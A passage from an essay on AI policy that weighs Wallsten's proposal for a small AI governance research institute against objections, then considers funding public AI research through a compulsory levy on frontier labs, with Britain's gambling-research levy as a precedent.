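Wallsten lists several reasons he might be wrong. Governance may increase concentration, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that ruin small ones. Controlling AI may be impractical without also controlling ordinary computing, and smugglers have already brought at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China. Governments may not need new ideas if they can adapt what already works in aviation, shipping and arms control, or divide the work among existing bodies. And AI may have no single, well-defined problem for an institute to solve. The internet developed through standards, competition and piecemeal laws without anyone planning it first.

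The first two are objections to regulation rather than to an institute, which could investigate them and conclude that the government should do less. The third is harder to answer, since existing groups could start sooner and $12 million a year would pay for a lot of their work. Wallsten replies that these groups depend on short grants and that nobody yet understands the competition in AI well enough to know which older arrangements to copy. He also argues that wasting $12 million a year would be a much smaller loss than lacking the research if it is needed in ten years. The same argument would justify almost any cheap institute, so the founders would need a way to tell whether this one was worth keeping. Wallsten proposes that they redesign or abandon it if it hasn't influenced a single policy or company decision after five years.

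This institute would study governance, so it wouldn't fill gaps in learning theory or interpretability. Mathematicians could use the same design, because they also need time more than chips. Researchers who want to train large models would need something closer to the "CERN for AI" that the Centre for Future Generations has proposed, with a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. Wallsten points out that governments would be likely to fight over where to put such a large project, who pays for it and who runs it.

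### Making the companies pay

The frontier labs could afford most of these measures. A 1% levy on OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would raise $500 million, which is more than a year of funding under the original NAIRR plan and twice Wallsten's entire endowment. None of the three frontier AI bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, includes such a levy.

How a company pays for research affects how much influence it has over that research. When it shares the cost of a particular project, as NSF wants companies to do for graduate fellowships, it can usually favour the topics it likes and withdraw if it dislikes the results. If it instead pays a levy that the tax office passes to a research council, it has no say over who gets the money.

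Britain has made this change for gambling research. Gambling companies used to donate towards research on gambling harm and its treatment, but many academics refused the money or distrusted studies funded by it. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay a statutory levy. A fifth of it goes to research, and UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, decides who receives that share. Researchers no longer have to ask the industry for money, but it is too early to know whether the research has improved.

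Even a compulsory levy would make research funding depend on the industry. If the labs halved their spending on compute, the levy would bring in half as much, probably just when universities were hoping to hire the people the labs had dismissed. A reserve fund could smooth out such drops. Officials might also become reluctant to slow an industry that paid for their programmes. And the levy would add nothing to total research funding if Congress cut NSF's budget by the amount it raised.
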